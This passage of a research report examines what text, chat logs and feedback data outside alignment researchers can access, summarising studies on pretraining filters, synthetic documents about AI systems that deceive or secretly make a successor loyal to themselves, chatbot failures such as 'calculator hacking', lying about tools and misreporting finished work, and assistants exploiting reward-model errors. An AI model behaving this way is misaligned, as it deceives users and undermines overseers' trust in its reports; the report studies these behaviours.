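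| OLMo 2 Mix | About 4 trillion tokens | Web pages, academic papers, mathematics, code; named for November 2024 | Similar, though the code comes from permissively licensed projects |
| FineWeb-Edu, as filtered by Fan and colleagues | 8% smaller than the original | Educational web pages from Common Crawl, 2013 onwards | Obeys opt-outs as of January 2025; no licence from most authors |
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes raw, 1.8 filtered | 30 sources, mainly English; collected late 2024 | Open licence or public domain |
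| Common Corpus | 7.4 terabytes | Many languages, so less English | Similar licences, but incomplete records for individual documents |

Licence labels on datasets can be misleading. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the licences on the original Dolma and on FineWeb cover each collection as a whole, not the individual documents, whose authors keep their copyright. The Pile, an earlier corpus, was subject to copyright takedown demands. Developers of open models generally accept this uncertainty about copyright. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as fully open if anyone could rebuild it from public data and code. It counts standard web corpora as open because they are widely available and familiar to researchers.

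Public-domain books have the firmest legal footing. In the United States, everything published before 1929 is in the public domain. The Common Pile includes about 137,000 scanned volumes from the member libraries of HathiTrust, a digital library, and about 207,000 more books from the Library of Congress and Project Gutenberg combined. With badly scanned text removed, these collections total about 100 gigabytes, or 25 billion tokens. They are useful for language and history but contain nothing about language models.

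The models trained on unlicensed public text are much stronger than Comma. *Olmo 3* compares its largest reasoning model, a later version called Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size whose training data are secret. It reports scores of 78.1% for Olmo and 70.9% for Qwen on a 2025 mathematics competition, and 86.4% for Olmo and 88.8% for Qwen on a broad test of academic knowledge. Public text was therefore enough to match a good open-weight model from 2025, though not the best models of late 2026.

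Newer releases serve researchers with less computing power. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes five fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They are meant for the same uses as Pythia, a 2023 family of models that researchers have used to study how models memorise text and acquire abilities.

### Alignment experiments that changed the text

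At least two groups outside the frontier companies have used public corpora to study how pretraining text affects safety. Each group trained several models from scratch and varied the training text from model to model.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined whether removing hazardous text from training data would make open-weight models safer. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the dangerous facts. Anyone who downloads the weights can undo the refusal training with a little further training. A model that never learned the facts should be harder to misuse.

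The text was 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a public web corpus, followed by 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. A first filter flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms associated with biological threats. Flagged documents went to a second filter, a small language model trained to recognise hazardous biology. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second filter and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

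The models had 6.9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chosen so that a model couldn't easily guess the answer from the wording, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one scored 35%. Random guessing would score 25%. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce general abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 300 million tokens of relevant biology. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards had.

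The protection fails if someone supplies the information. When the prompt contained a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it.

This study could probably have used licensed text alone. The Common Pile has nearly four million biomedical articles from PubMed Central, a public archive, so there would be hazardous knowledge to remove. It also has almost enough text for a training run of this length without repeating any. But biology makes up a much larger share of it than of the web, so the same filter would remove more and might do more damage to ordinary scientific knowledge.

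O'Brien and colleagues used one restricted source to train their second filter. It was a collection of hazardous biology papers, which its owners have good reason to share only with registered researchers.

The other experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models trained on text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power become more likely to act the same way. The web is full of such text, including stories, news and research. The experiment also used DCLM and models with 6.9 billion parameters, and it reused the unfiltered model from O'Brien and colleagues instead of training a new one.

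Researchers compared four kinds of training text: ordinary web text, the same text without most discussion of AI, and two versions of the ordinary text with about 1% of artificial documents added. In one version, these documents showed AI systems behaving badly when facing a difficult choice, and in the other they showed them behaving well. To test the models, the researchers described a situation to an AI assistant and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. In one situation, the assistant is designing its own successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to it.

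The artificial documents covered the same scenarios as one set of questions, which came from articles about AI safety. Tice and colleagues wrote no matching documents for a second set, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
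| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The bottom row is the strongest evidence, because the improvement is large and carries over to the second set of questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions, and a model guessing between two options would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% baseline may reflect a weak model's confusion more than bad intentions. Removing AI discussion helped, but it also left the models with less knowledge of the subject.

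All four models then went through identical post-training. When also told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

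Openly licensed text would be enough for part of this study. A researcher could add the artificial documents to the Common Pile and would probably see a similar effect. But these documents would break the corpus's rules, because commercial models such as GPT-5 Mini generated some of them.

Comparing ordinary and filtered web text, by contrast, requires a corpus that contains the existing discussion of AI in roughly its natural proportions, because the aim is to measure how that discussion affects a model. The Common Pile has little news and few personal blogs, and its public-domain books predate the subject. Text about AI also changes quickly, and a corpus collected in 2024 has none of the later coverage. Of the alignment questions considered here, this is the clearest case where openly licensed text is a poor substitute, and where the closing of news sites could matter even if general knowledge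 scores stay the same.

### From small models to frontier ones

None of these experiments used a model near the frontier, and the results may change with scale. Fan and colleagues tested their small models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, written by DeepSeek-R1, about facts in New York Times articles. The unrestricted model scored 28.9% and the one trained in compliance with opt-outs scored 27.5%, both barely above the 25% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 91.7% without seeing the articles. The small models had learned so few of these facts that removing the articles from their training data could hardly lower their scores.

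Larger models also memorise more of their training text, so restricted pages might matter more for them. The evidence is mixed on whether longer training has the same effect. Including medical text improved PubMedQA results after 1.7 trillion tokens of training but not after 100 billion. But Fan and colleagues found that the gap shrank with longer training across the wider set of factual questions.

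The tests are as much of a problem for alignment research as the models. Tice and colleagues used single questions with two answers because their models couldn't carry out long tasks or use tools. Choosing the right answer to such a question is weak evidence of what an agent would do with access to someone's files. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, although frontier companies now use it heavily. Reinforcement learning might weaken the effects of pretraining or leave them in place. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which those effects grew with model size and the amount of data, but they don't know how their own result would scale.

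The biology result has a different limitation because frontier models often search the web as agents, and a filtered model can use hazardous information it finds there. Even if filtering works as well in a large model as in a small one, it might provide less protection.

The safest finding to generalise to larger models is that such effects exist. A 6.9-billion-parameter model is enough to show that pretraining text can change behaviour after post-training, which gives frontier developers a reason to check their own models. The exact figures, such as a fall from 45% to 9%, are poor predictions for a much larger model.

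Researchers can get better evidence by testing several model sizes instead of one. The five Olmicro models cover a tenfold range of sizes, and the Olmo 3 models, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, extend it. If an effect grew steadily from the smallest model to the largest, it would be more reasonable to expect it in frontier models. Such a study would take a lot of computing, especially if each model had to be trained from scratch.

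### Is computing power the tighter limit?

Some would say that outsiders have enough text already and that the real obstacle is the cost of training on it. The published figures support this for now. *Olmo 3* prices an hour on an H100, a chip widely used for AI training, at $2. At that rate, the costs are:

| Training run | H100 hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One *Deep Ignorance* model, 6.9 billion parameters | 15,600 | $31,000 |
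| One *Alignment Pretraining* model, 6.9 billion parameters | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |

These are the costs of the successful runs alone, and the whole projects cost more. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for all their pretraining. The Olmo figure covers 56 days on 1,024 chips and leaves out most of the earlier research. The text for all three was free to download.

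An experiment like Tice and colleagues', with four versions of the text, would cost about $11 million at the scale of Olmo 3. Even at their smaller scale, Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat runs to see how much the results varied by chance. Fan and colleagues likewise say that an academic budget limited the size of their models. Lin and colleagues trained a model from scratch with only a handful of chips, but it only ranks search results.

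Some experiments avoid most of this cost. Tice and colleagues also tried adding their documents about well-behaved AI in a short final stage of pretraining, one billion tokens long. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, slightly more often than the model that had received such documents throughout pretraining (13.2%). A stage of that length would take about 170 H100 hours on a 32-billion-parameter model, if compute rises in proportion to model size. At $2 an hour, that would cost less than $400, excluding post-training and testing.

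Researchers can start from an already trained model to study the effect of adding text, but not of removing it. If the model was trained on the web's stories about AI, they can't use it to see what it would have been like without them. They have to train a new model from scratch, which makes the question that most needs realistic text one of the most expensive to study.

Other research needs the text and very little computing. With Olmo 3, researchers can trace a model's reasoning back to documents in its training data and check whether test questions were in those data. Checking for test questions matters in research on reinforcement learning, because studies of open-weight models have found that meaningless rewards can improve scores as much as correct ones. *Olmo 3* attributes such results to test material in the undisclosed training data. Researchers would have needed access to the text,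 rather than more computing power, to discover the problem.

Governments can also provide computing power more easily than rights to text. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing gave Tice and colleagues access to its machines, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre supported the work by Fan and colleagues, but neither centre could have given them the right to use a publisher's archive.

Computing is a tighter limit than text only because the text is free. Ten thousand HarperCollins books would cost about $50 million, as much as 18 training runs for Olmo 3. If the books averaged 100,000 words, they would supply about 0.02% of the tokens in Olmo 3's training mixture. No university could replace the public web corpora at such prices. If copyright claims forced those corpora offline, researchers would have to rely on collections like the Common Pile, and text would become the tighter limit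 for any study that depends on what the web contains.

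## Can public chat collections replace the conversations that companies hold?

Web text was public before AI companies used it, so researchers still have old copies of pages that have since closed. Conversations with a commercial chatbot go to the company's servers, so outsiders have no copies. Outside researchers have to work with conversations that volunteers agreed to make public, histories that users donate, and whatever summaries the companies release.

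### Why real conversations matter

Hand-written test prompts can't show how often users encounter a failure. Suppose a model invents a source in response to 60 of 200 prompts designed to make it do so. The 30% failure rate applies only to those prompts. Ordinary users might see an invented source in one conversation in ten or one in ten thousand, and a developer deciding what to fix first needs to know which rate is closer to the truth.

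Usage data also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking learned in training to use its search tool as a calculator. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two OpenAI researchers, describe this "calculator hacking" in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* An evaluator without access to logs would have had little reason to test for it.

Prompts from real use also look less like tests to a model, although a newer model may have been trained on prompts that have been public for years.

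### Who used WildChat

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the *WildChat* dataset by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement on data collection and then confirm in a second window that their data might be published. From 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024, the service collected about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. The GPT-4 version was offline from July to October 2023 for budget reasons.

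A free and anonymous service attracts particular kinds of people. Zhao and colleagues expected many users to come from the IT community, because of where they hosted the chatbot, and from the Reddit forums that shared its link. About a quarter of the users had IP addresses in Russia or China, where OpenAI didn't officially offer ChatGPT.

The IT background isn't obvious from people's requests. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 6.7% of the English ones involved coding and 61.9% involved help with writing, including creative writing. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that more than a third of over 500,000 English conversations involved generating fiction. A few heavy users dominated this activity, including one who revised the same story about a time-travelling news editor in more than 30 conversations.

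Repeated prompts make a public chat collection smaller than it looks. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, split public chat logs into one part for exploration and another for checking the results. In the second part, 61% of the harassment requests repeated a prompt from the first. A researcher who treats each copy as a separate observation will be too confident in the result.

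Anonymity probably also encouraged users to write things they would avoid on a site with accounts. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic. One of the classifiers, OpenAI's, flagged 6.1% of all users' messages, about twice its rate for LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. Nearly nine in ten of the messages it flagged were sexual.

The public version of WildChat leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, so a researcher who uses it to study harassment, self-harm or sexual content will probably underestimate how common they are. Zhao and colleagues also removed names, phone numbers and email addresses, and held back 14,743 conversations for a benchmark.

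LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations with 25 models, all from one website. The site's operators also gathered votes on which answers people preferred. The dataset covers more models than WildChat, but its users wrote shorter prompts, averaging 70 tokens compared with 296. English accounts for 78% of its turns (a turn is one user message and its answer), compared with 53% of WildChat's.

A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025, but the later data are less useful because some probably came from programs using the free service in bulk. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how chatbot use changes over time, found sudden spikes in traffic caused by many prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation. The study therefore used only conversations from before September 2024.

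### OpenAI's check against private conversations

WildChat's users are unusual, but the dataset could still be a good proxy for real use if models fail about as often on both. Sheahan and Carroll tested this in June 2026. They randomly sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new final answer for each.

Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the answers for 19 kinds of failure. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as help with violence or self-harm. The others included inventing facts, hiding uncertainty and falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the failure rates with estimates from private ChatGPT traffic, based on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

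There was little reason to expect a match between the WildChat conversations and the private ones. The WildChat conversations were two to three years older, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. In 3% of the sample, the user only said hello.

The WildChat rates nevertheless predicted the private ones fairly well. The two differed by a factor of 3.6 on average, and their correlation was 0.65, where 1 would mean that the points fell exactly on a line. The most common failures were about 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest, so even a rough prediction separates rare problems from frequent ones.

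For a failure with a predicted rate of 0.1%, the errors work out as follows:

| Size of error | Lowest true rate | Highest true rate | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3.6-fold, the average | 0.028% | 0.36% | About 280 to 3,600 |
| 11-fold, the limit for 95% of predictions | 0.009% | 1.1% | About 90 to 11,000 |

Because the 3.6-fold error is an average, some true rates fall outside the range in the second row. An outsider could use such a prediction to decide whether a failure deserves attention, but not to check a company's claim to have halved the rate.

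Old data cause only part of the error. OpenAI can make the same kind of prediction from its own recent conversations, and those predictions aren't exact either, but the errors from WildChat were 1.86 times as large.

Outside evaluators usually can't see the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without it. The average error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for hidden uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because a grader who can't read the reasoning has trouble telling what the model was unsure about.

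WildChat did much worse on failures involving agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Six of the 19 categories involved agents, including lying about tools and misreporting completed work. Prediction errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably account for much of that difference, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11. WildChat did reproduce calculator hacking, one of the six, at about the right rate for GPT-5.1.

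The 37-fold figure may still be too optimistic for agents in general, because the private data came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nobody has published a similar check for long coding sessions, and WildChat has almost nothing like them.

Regenerating one answer also misses failures that develop over a conversation, because the earlier answers still come from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and the user never replies to the new model. This method won't detect a model that gradually leads someone into a false belief over several weeks.

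An outsider could carry out most of this study, since WildChat is free and many models can grade answers, but would not have the private failure rate. Only OpenAI could discover that the average error was 3.6-fold rather than 36-fold, and only Anthropic or Google could find the corresponding figure for Claude or Gemini. The result also applies to five models that OpenAI ran with the same safety systems as in ChatGPT. A university that uses a model through its API may be testing a different system.

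WildChat may be safer for comparing models than for estimating exact rates. Within each category, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by their private rates and again by their WildChat rates. The rankings agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.57.

Sheahan and Carroll also tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial high-stakes conversations, and the two methods ranked these models in nearly the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the WildChat results may reflect a general tendency towards safe behaviour, or that everyday mistakes may largely determine Petri's overall scores. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious failures. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models. Using another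 judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

### What company reports leave out

Most public knowledge of how people use chatbots comes from the companies' own reports, such as OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* from September 2025. The AI Observatory, a project of MIT, Stanford and other institutions, set out to provide an independent source. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that the project pooled 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. About 5,000 people held these conversations with 52 models between 2023 and 2025, and all of them consented to the collection. Shayne Longpre, who led the 2024 audit of robots.txt files, is one of the project's leaders.

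MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports that a filter Anthropic uses to select work-related conversations would have removed 48% of the Observatory's conversations. The excluded conversations were disproportionately about health, relationships, harassment, and sexual or illegal subjects. Alignment researchers have particular reason to study these, because bad answers in them can do serious harm.

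Filtering for work is reasonable in a report about the economy, but readers may assume the result covers all use. The 48% also describes the Observatory's mixture of datasets, not Claude's traffic, and technical work seems to make up a larger share of Claude use than of ChatGPT use. According to a comparison of company reports in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), computing and mathematics made up 35% of Claude conversations in February 2026. Messages unrelated to work made up over 70% of consumer ChatGPT use in mid-2025.

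These reports cover different products, periods and users, and they categorize conversations differently. None of the AI companies' reports in the comparison estimates what share of conversations is political. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of an American panel, puts the share at 7.8%, counting conversations about politics, government or law.

Broad categories can also hide differences that matter for safety. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) point out in *How People Use ChatGPT* that OpenAI's category "Practical Guidance" doesn't distinguish questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. They analysed chat histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that the share of conversations in which people express themselves had grown from a few percent to about a fifth or more in all four countries. An evaluator who relies on English prompts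 and treats emotional support separately from practical tasks would miss much of this.

The Observatory is better at revealing gaps in company reports than at measuring failures. A problem that occurs in 0.01% of conversations would appear only two or three times in a collection of this size. In the collection, coding is more common with Anthropic's models, roleplay with Gemini and politics with Grok. But there are fewer than 500 conversations per model on average, and the differences may partly reflect who contributed to which dataset.

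### Anthropic's pilot of aggregate access

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR, study its usage data without reading any conversations, as it describes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. The groups used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Clio*.

A researcher writes a question, such as whether the assistant disagrees with the user. Claude answers it for every conversation in a sample, and the system groups similar answers and writes a short description of each group. It discards groups with too few people or conversations. The researcher sees only the descriptions and the counts.

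Each outside group received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the ordinary Claude app, while METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which gave it evidence on the kind of use that WildChat lacks. But all the conversations came from consumer plans, so the pilot left out companies with Team or Enterprise plans and businesses that build on Anthropic's models. Strauss and colleagues had already noted that Clio left out the latter.

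The research groups chose their own questions and could publish findings that Anthropic disliked. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) limits the company's review to user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential business information, and accuracy. Anthropic made the final decision about what data to share. It altered or removed 2% to 3% of the groups of answers in each study, covering 3% to 4% of the conversations, mostly where they described how people had bypassed its safeguards. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the question's poor wording had made them misleading.

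That arrangement seems fairly generous, especially since academic partnerships with AI companies typically require the company's approval to publish. The obvious limitation is that Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted. It has since released the aggregate results to everyone, so other researchers can reanalyse them, but they can't run new queries on the data.

The pilot was also slow. The partnerships began in February, and when Anthropic published its account in August, two of the three groups were still finishing their write-ups. Anthropic found the work expensive because its staff checked every group of answers by hand. It hasn't yet decided how many more studies it can support.

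Anthropic's researchers revise the questions they ask about conversations many times over several weeks. Repeated privacy reviews would have made this impractical for outside researchers, so they first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data, which has less casual and creative use.

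Such mistakes are hard to notice with only aggregate access. In an invented example from Anthropic, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running. It has to answer even if the user only wanted book recommendations, and might conclude that the person prefers sitting down. Anyone who could read the conversation would see the mistake, but a researcher who sees only the category might report a widespread dislike of exercise.

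Questions about harm are especially likely to produce misleading results. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", it will usually find something. The instructions for describing groups also favour descriptions that identify harmful behaviour, so ordinary agreement can be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic warns against using these groups to make strong claims about how common a harm is. It recommends fixed categories for counting, which would help, but its published accuracy tests cover only conversation topics, not judgements about Claude's behaviour.

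The studies produced findings that WildChat could not have supplied. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved delegating work that affects other people or is hard to undo, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. METR's preliminary results indicate that newer models save programmers more time. However, these findings are about how people use Claude and provide little evidence of how often it deceives users.

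### Donated chat histories

Users can also export their conversations and give them to researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The participants' conversations ran from December 2022 to January 2026 and contained about 826,000 turns.

The donated histories are much richer than WildChat. Nearly 95% of users in WildChat-4.8M have only one conversation, so Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 of its heaviest users. The donors averaged six turns per conversation and had been active for 714 days, compared with 2.6 turns and 333 days for the WildChat users. The donors also didn't know when they were chatting that researchers would read what they wrote, whereas WildChat's users had agreed to publication before they began.

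With complete histories, researchers can follow changes over time. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which participants followed at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%. The increase was most noticeable after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

Long records are even more important for studying psychological harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them, an average of over 20,000 messages each. Declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. The study can't show how common such harm is, because researchers selected people who reported it. It also can't show whether these statements prolonged the conversations or resulted from their length.

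Researchers can also use donated logs to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) took excerpts from chat logs and had newer models continue the conversation. GPT-5.4 scored 70% on discouraging self-harm, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. WildChat would be a poor source for such a test because its conversations are short.

Like WildChat's visitors, donors are not typical of all users. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and 61% of their participants were men. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people through a website for paid online tasks. Donors may also leave things out. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, used 553 transcripts that users of Replika and Character.AI had chosen to share. The researchers kept only 145 after removing very short conversations and roleplay unrelated to the user's real life.

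The bigger difficulty is that other researchers often can't see the records. Karnam and colleagues don't share theirs with third parties and will delete them within three years of finishing the project. Rutgers collected 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from its panel but publishes only totals. The table compares these sources with the public collections, including *ShareChat* (2025), which gathered conversations that people had already made public.

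| Source | People | Conversations | What other researchers can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 2024 release | About 205,000 addresses | 1.04 million | Conversations, except those flagged as toxic |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | About 210,000 | 1 million | Conversations |
| *ShareChat*, language-filtered version | Not known | 129,584 | Conversations |
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 | 138,231 | Published results |
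| Rutgers University | 65,689 adults in the published figures | 3.4 million | Totals |
| Anthropic's pilot | Not known | About 750,000 | Descriptions of groups, and counts |

The conversations that other researchers can read are mostly short or hand-picked. ShareChat covers several products, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts only 911 conversations with Claude in it, compared with 94,086 with ChatGPT. People also tend to share conversations they find funny, useful or alarming, so ShareChat is better for finding examples than for estimating rates.

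Users' consent doesn't necessarily make their conversations available for research, because a company may collect them to sell. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) analysed 317 records from a private database owned by Aiso, which helps brands appear in chatbots' answers. The users had agreed to the use of their conversations, but outside researchers still need Aiso's permission to see them.

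To make donation more attractive, *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) offers donors a report on their own chatbot use. This could attract people who wouldn't take part for a few dollars, though they would probably be the ones most curious about their habits.

### Privacy as a reason for closure

Publishers mostly close their sites to protect their income or control the use of their work. AI companies have a different reason to withhold conversations, which is that users might be harmed if anyone else read them. Even an independent nonprofit with no competitors would have to keep most of these conversations private.

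Removing names isn't enough to protect privacy, because someone who mentions a job, a small town and a rare illness may still be identifiable. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) searched 1.24 million user messages for personal disclosures. Of the messages it flagged, a quarter were about work or education and 11.6% were about the person's mental state. Disclosures continued throughout people's histories, so the longest records, which are the most useful for research, also reveal the most about a person.

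WildChat involves the same trade-off. Zhao and colleagues replaced IP addresses with codes. Researchers can use these to link one person's conversations and study heavy users, but anyone who identifies a person from one conversation can then find the others. A user also can't consent on behalf of a partner or colleague whose troubles they discuss.

Withholding the records protects users but makes the research harder to check. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot that can't be released publicly, so it repeated the analyses on WildChat. Another group can rerun the WildChat analyses but not the Copilot ones.

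Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold conversations. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, argues in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) that they withhold usage information partly to protect users and partly to keep it from competitors. Companies' practices can also look inconsistent with their concern for privacy. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested 20 chatbots and found analytics services on 17 and advertising services on 12. This doesn't prove that the services receive the text of conversations, and poor privacy in one respect wouldn't justify publishing conversation logs.

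Aggregate access avoids much of the privacy risk. Before releasing the results of its pilot, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users. They couldn't identify anyone, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. The test covered short descriptions of large groups of conversations, so it isn't evidence that releasing the conversations themselves would be safe.

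Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding failure rates than for withholding conversations. Sheahan and Carroll compared WildChat with private data and published rates and statistical comparisons, but no private conversations. Other companies could do the same for their own models, and OpenAI could do it for Codex.

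## Can outsiders afford human feedback and expert annotation?

Conversation logs record a model's answers but not how good they were, so developers pay people to compare answers, write better ones or draw up grading criteria. Outsiders can't recreate a company's logs, but they can hire their own annotators, so the obstacle to getting this kind of data is mostly money.

### From a comparison to a reward model

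Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn language models into usable assistants, starts with people comparing a model's answers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk to Anthropic's early models, which offered two answers at each step. Some workers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one.

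People can't judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the usual way to connect scores with choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

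$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose two explanations of a tax rule score 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference.

Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first explanation (−ln 0.73) and 1.31 if they chose the second (−ln 0.27). Either way, training shifts the scores in favour of the chosen answer, but the adjustment is about 2.7 times as strong for the second explanation, to which the model had given the lower probability.

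After training on many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has judged, and the developer trains the assistant to get higher scores. The formula does not include people's reasons for preferring an answer. If annotators tend to choose longer or more flattering answers, the reward model will give such answers higher scores, and the assistant will learn to produce them.

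The assistant can also exploit errors in the reward model that no annotator would make. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They trained assistants against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores roughly agreed for the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores, which suggests the assistants were exploiting its errors. Anyone with a public set of comparisons and enough computing power can run a similar experiment.

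### Expert solutions, grading criteria and simulated work

Comparisons are now only one part of post-training. A developer can also pay a chemist to write out the solution to a hard problem, then train the model to reproduce that solution. Lambert reports that answers written by stronger models have largely replaced human demonstrations, except on some of the hardest problems. People still write many of the prompts and the most difficult tasks.

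For questions without a single correct answer, developers use rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition, with a rubric of ten criteria. One requires exactly five artefacts, another requires each to come from a different culture and period, and others concern clarity and style. A grading model checks an answer against the list and turns the result into a reward. Some rubrics award up to five points for an essential fact and deduct one or two for a common mistake.

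Simulated work tasks go further by giving a model software to operate. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. Barber and Denain describe tasks such as summarising revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program. The model tries the task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training reinforces the successful ones.

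A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts succeed or all fail. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Developers constantly need harder tasks and soon have little use for the old ones.

Graders also have loopholes. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a bug may look up the solution in a later version of the same code. Buyers want tasks without such loopholes, but some alignment researchers want to study how models find them. Public code repositories are probably enough for much of that research, but a realistic study of agents doing office work needs copies of business software, which cost far more.

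### Anthropic's case for sharing, and what followed

Bai and colleagues argued that developers should keep alignment data separate from commercial data and share them openly, rather than treat them as an asset. They reasoned that outsiders can't check safety claims if each organisation keeps its evidence to itself. They also suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a high-quality preference dataset, so that the choices aren't left to private companies.

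Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons with the paper and its harmlessness comparisons later. Together they make up the dataset known as HH-RLHF.

Bai and colleagues saw no argument that sharing alignment data could be dangerous, but they also pointed out that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can reverse the reward and train a harmful one. The risk was probably small for crowdworkers' conversations with a 2022 model, but it would be larger for a rubric in which biologists explain what makes a weapons protocol work.

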